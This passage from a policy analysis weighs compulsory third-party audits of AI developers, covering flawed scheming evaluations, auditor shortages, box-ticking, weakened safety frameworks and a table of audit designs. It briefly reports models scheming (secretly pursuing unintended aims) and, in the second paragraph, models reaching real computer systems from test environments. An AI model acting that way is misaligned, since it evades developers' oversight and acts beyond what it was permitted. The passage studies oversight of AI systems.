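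A more serious objection is that the methods are not ready. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming (when a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend) because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, said the field was "in disarray", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. If a law required today's tests, developers might keep running them after researchers had found better ones, and a pass could give the public false confidence.

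Outside testers can also cause accidents. In 2026 several companies' models reached real computer systems from test environments supplied by Irregular, a security firm. Anthropic found three such cases among more than 141,000 test runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular said the incidents its customers disclosed all came from the same fault in one test scenario. If a mandate sent every developer to the same few auditors, one auditor's mistake could affect them all. SC Media therefore recommends that evaluators record the configuration of each test, so that clients can learn later whether a fault affected their tests.

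The shortage of auditors is easy to underestimate. If 60 people are qualified and each audit takes six of them four months, they can complete 30 audits a year. Ten developers that each released four models a year would need 40. Rules that barred auditors from working at two companies or required them to rotate would make the shortage worse. Compulsory audits would then put the auditors themselves under schedule pressure.

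Critics also fear box-ticking, in which the developer produces the right documents and the auditor only confirms that they exist. Falsified test results at the Bradken foundry passed this kind of check for about three decades. AI developers also write the frameworks that an auditor would judge them against, so a company can avoid failing an audit for breaking a promise to pause by removing the promise first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their frameworks.

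These are strong reasons not to write one set of capability tests into law or treat a pass as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to have no audits. Even without a mature science of AI, an auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who shortened them, and how staff responded to an alarm. A law could require those checks now, make companies justify any loosening of their frameworks to the auditor, and let a public body update the technical tests. Legislators could start with the few largest developers and add others as more people learn to do audits.

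### How the designs compare

In this table, financial independence depends on who chooses and pays the checker, and the power to delay means formal power to hold back or withdraw a model. The table omits the Illinois audits and the FRONTIER bill.

| Design | Financial independence | Access | Power to delay | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Partial: the company chose METR | Close to an employee's, with some exclusions | None | METR publishes, with narrow redactions |
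| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Partial: the company chose Apollo and supplies its computing power | Agreed models, periods and staff | None | Two reports, after redactions |
| Pooled fund (proposal) | Strong, if companies cannot stop paying | Needs the companies' consent or a law | None | Left to future standards |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None: no outside check required | Developer decides | None | Developer publishes its framework and a summary of its assessments |
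| California's SB 813, as introduced | Weak: the developer chooses a state-approved certifier | Set by the certifier's rules | None, but the developer can lose a legal defence | Certifier reports to the state |
| California's AB 1405 (bill) | Limits on conflicts of interest | None added | None | Public register of auditors |
| EU code of practice | Weak: the developer chooses, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | Enough for the evaluators to do their tests | Evaluators have none; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Report to the regulator, and a public summary where needed |
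| White House accord | Weak: the company chooses | Company decides | None | None that anyone can enforce |
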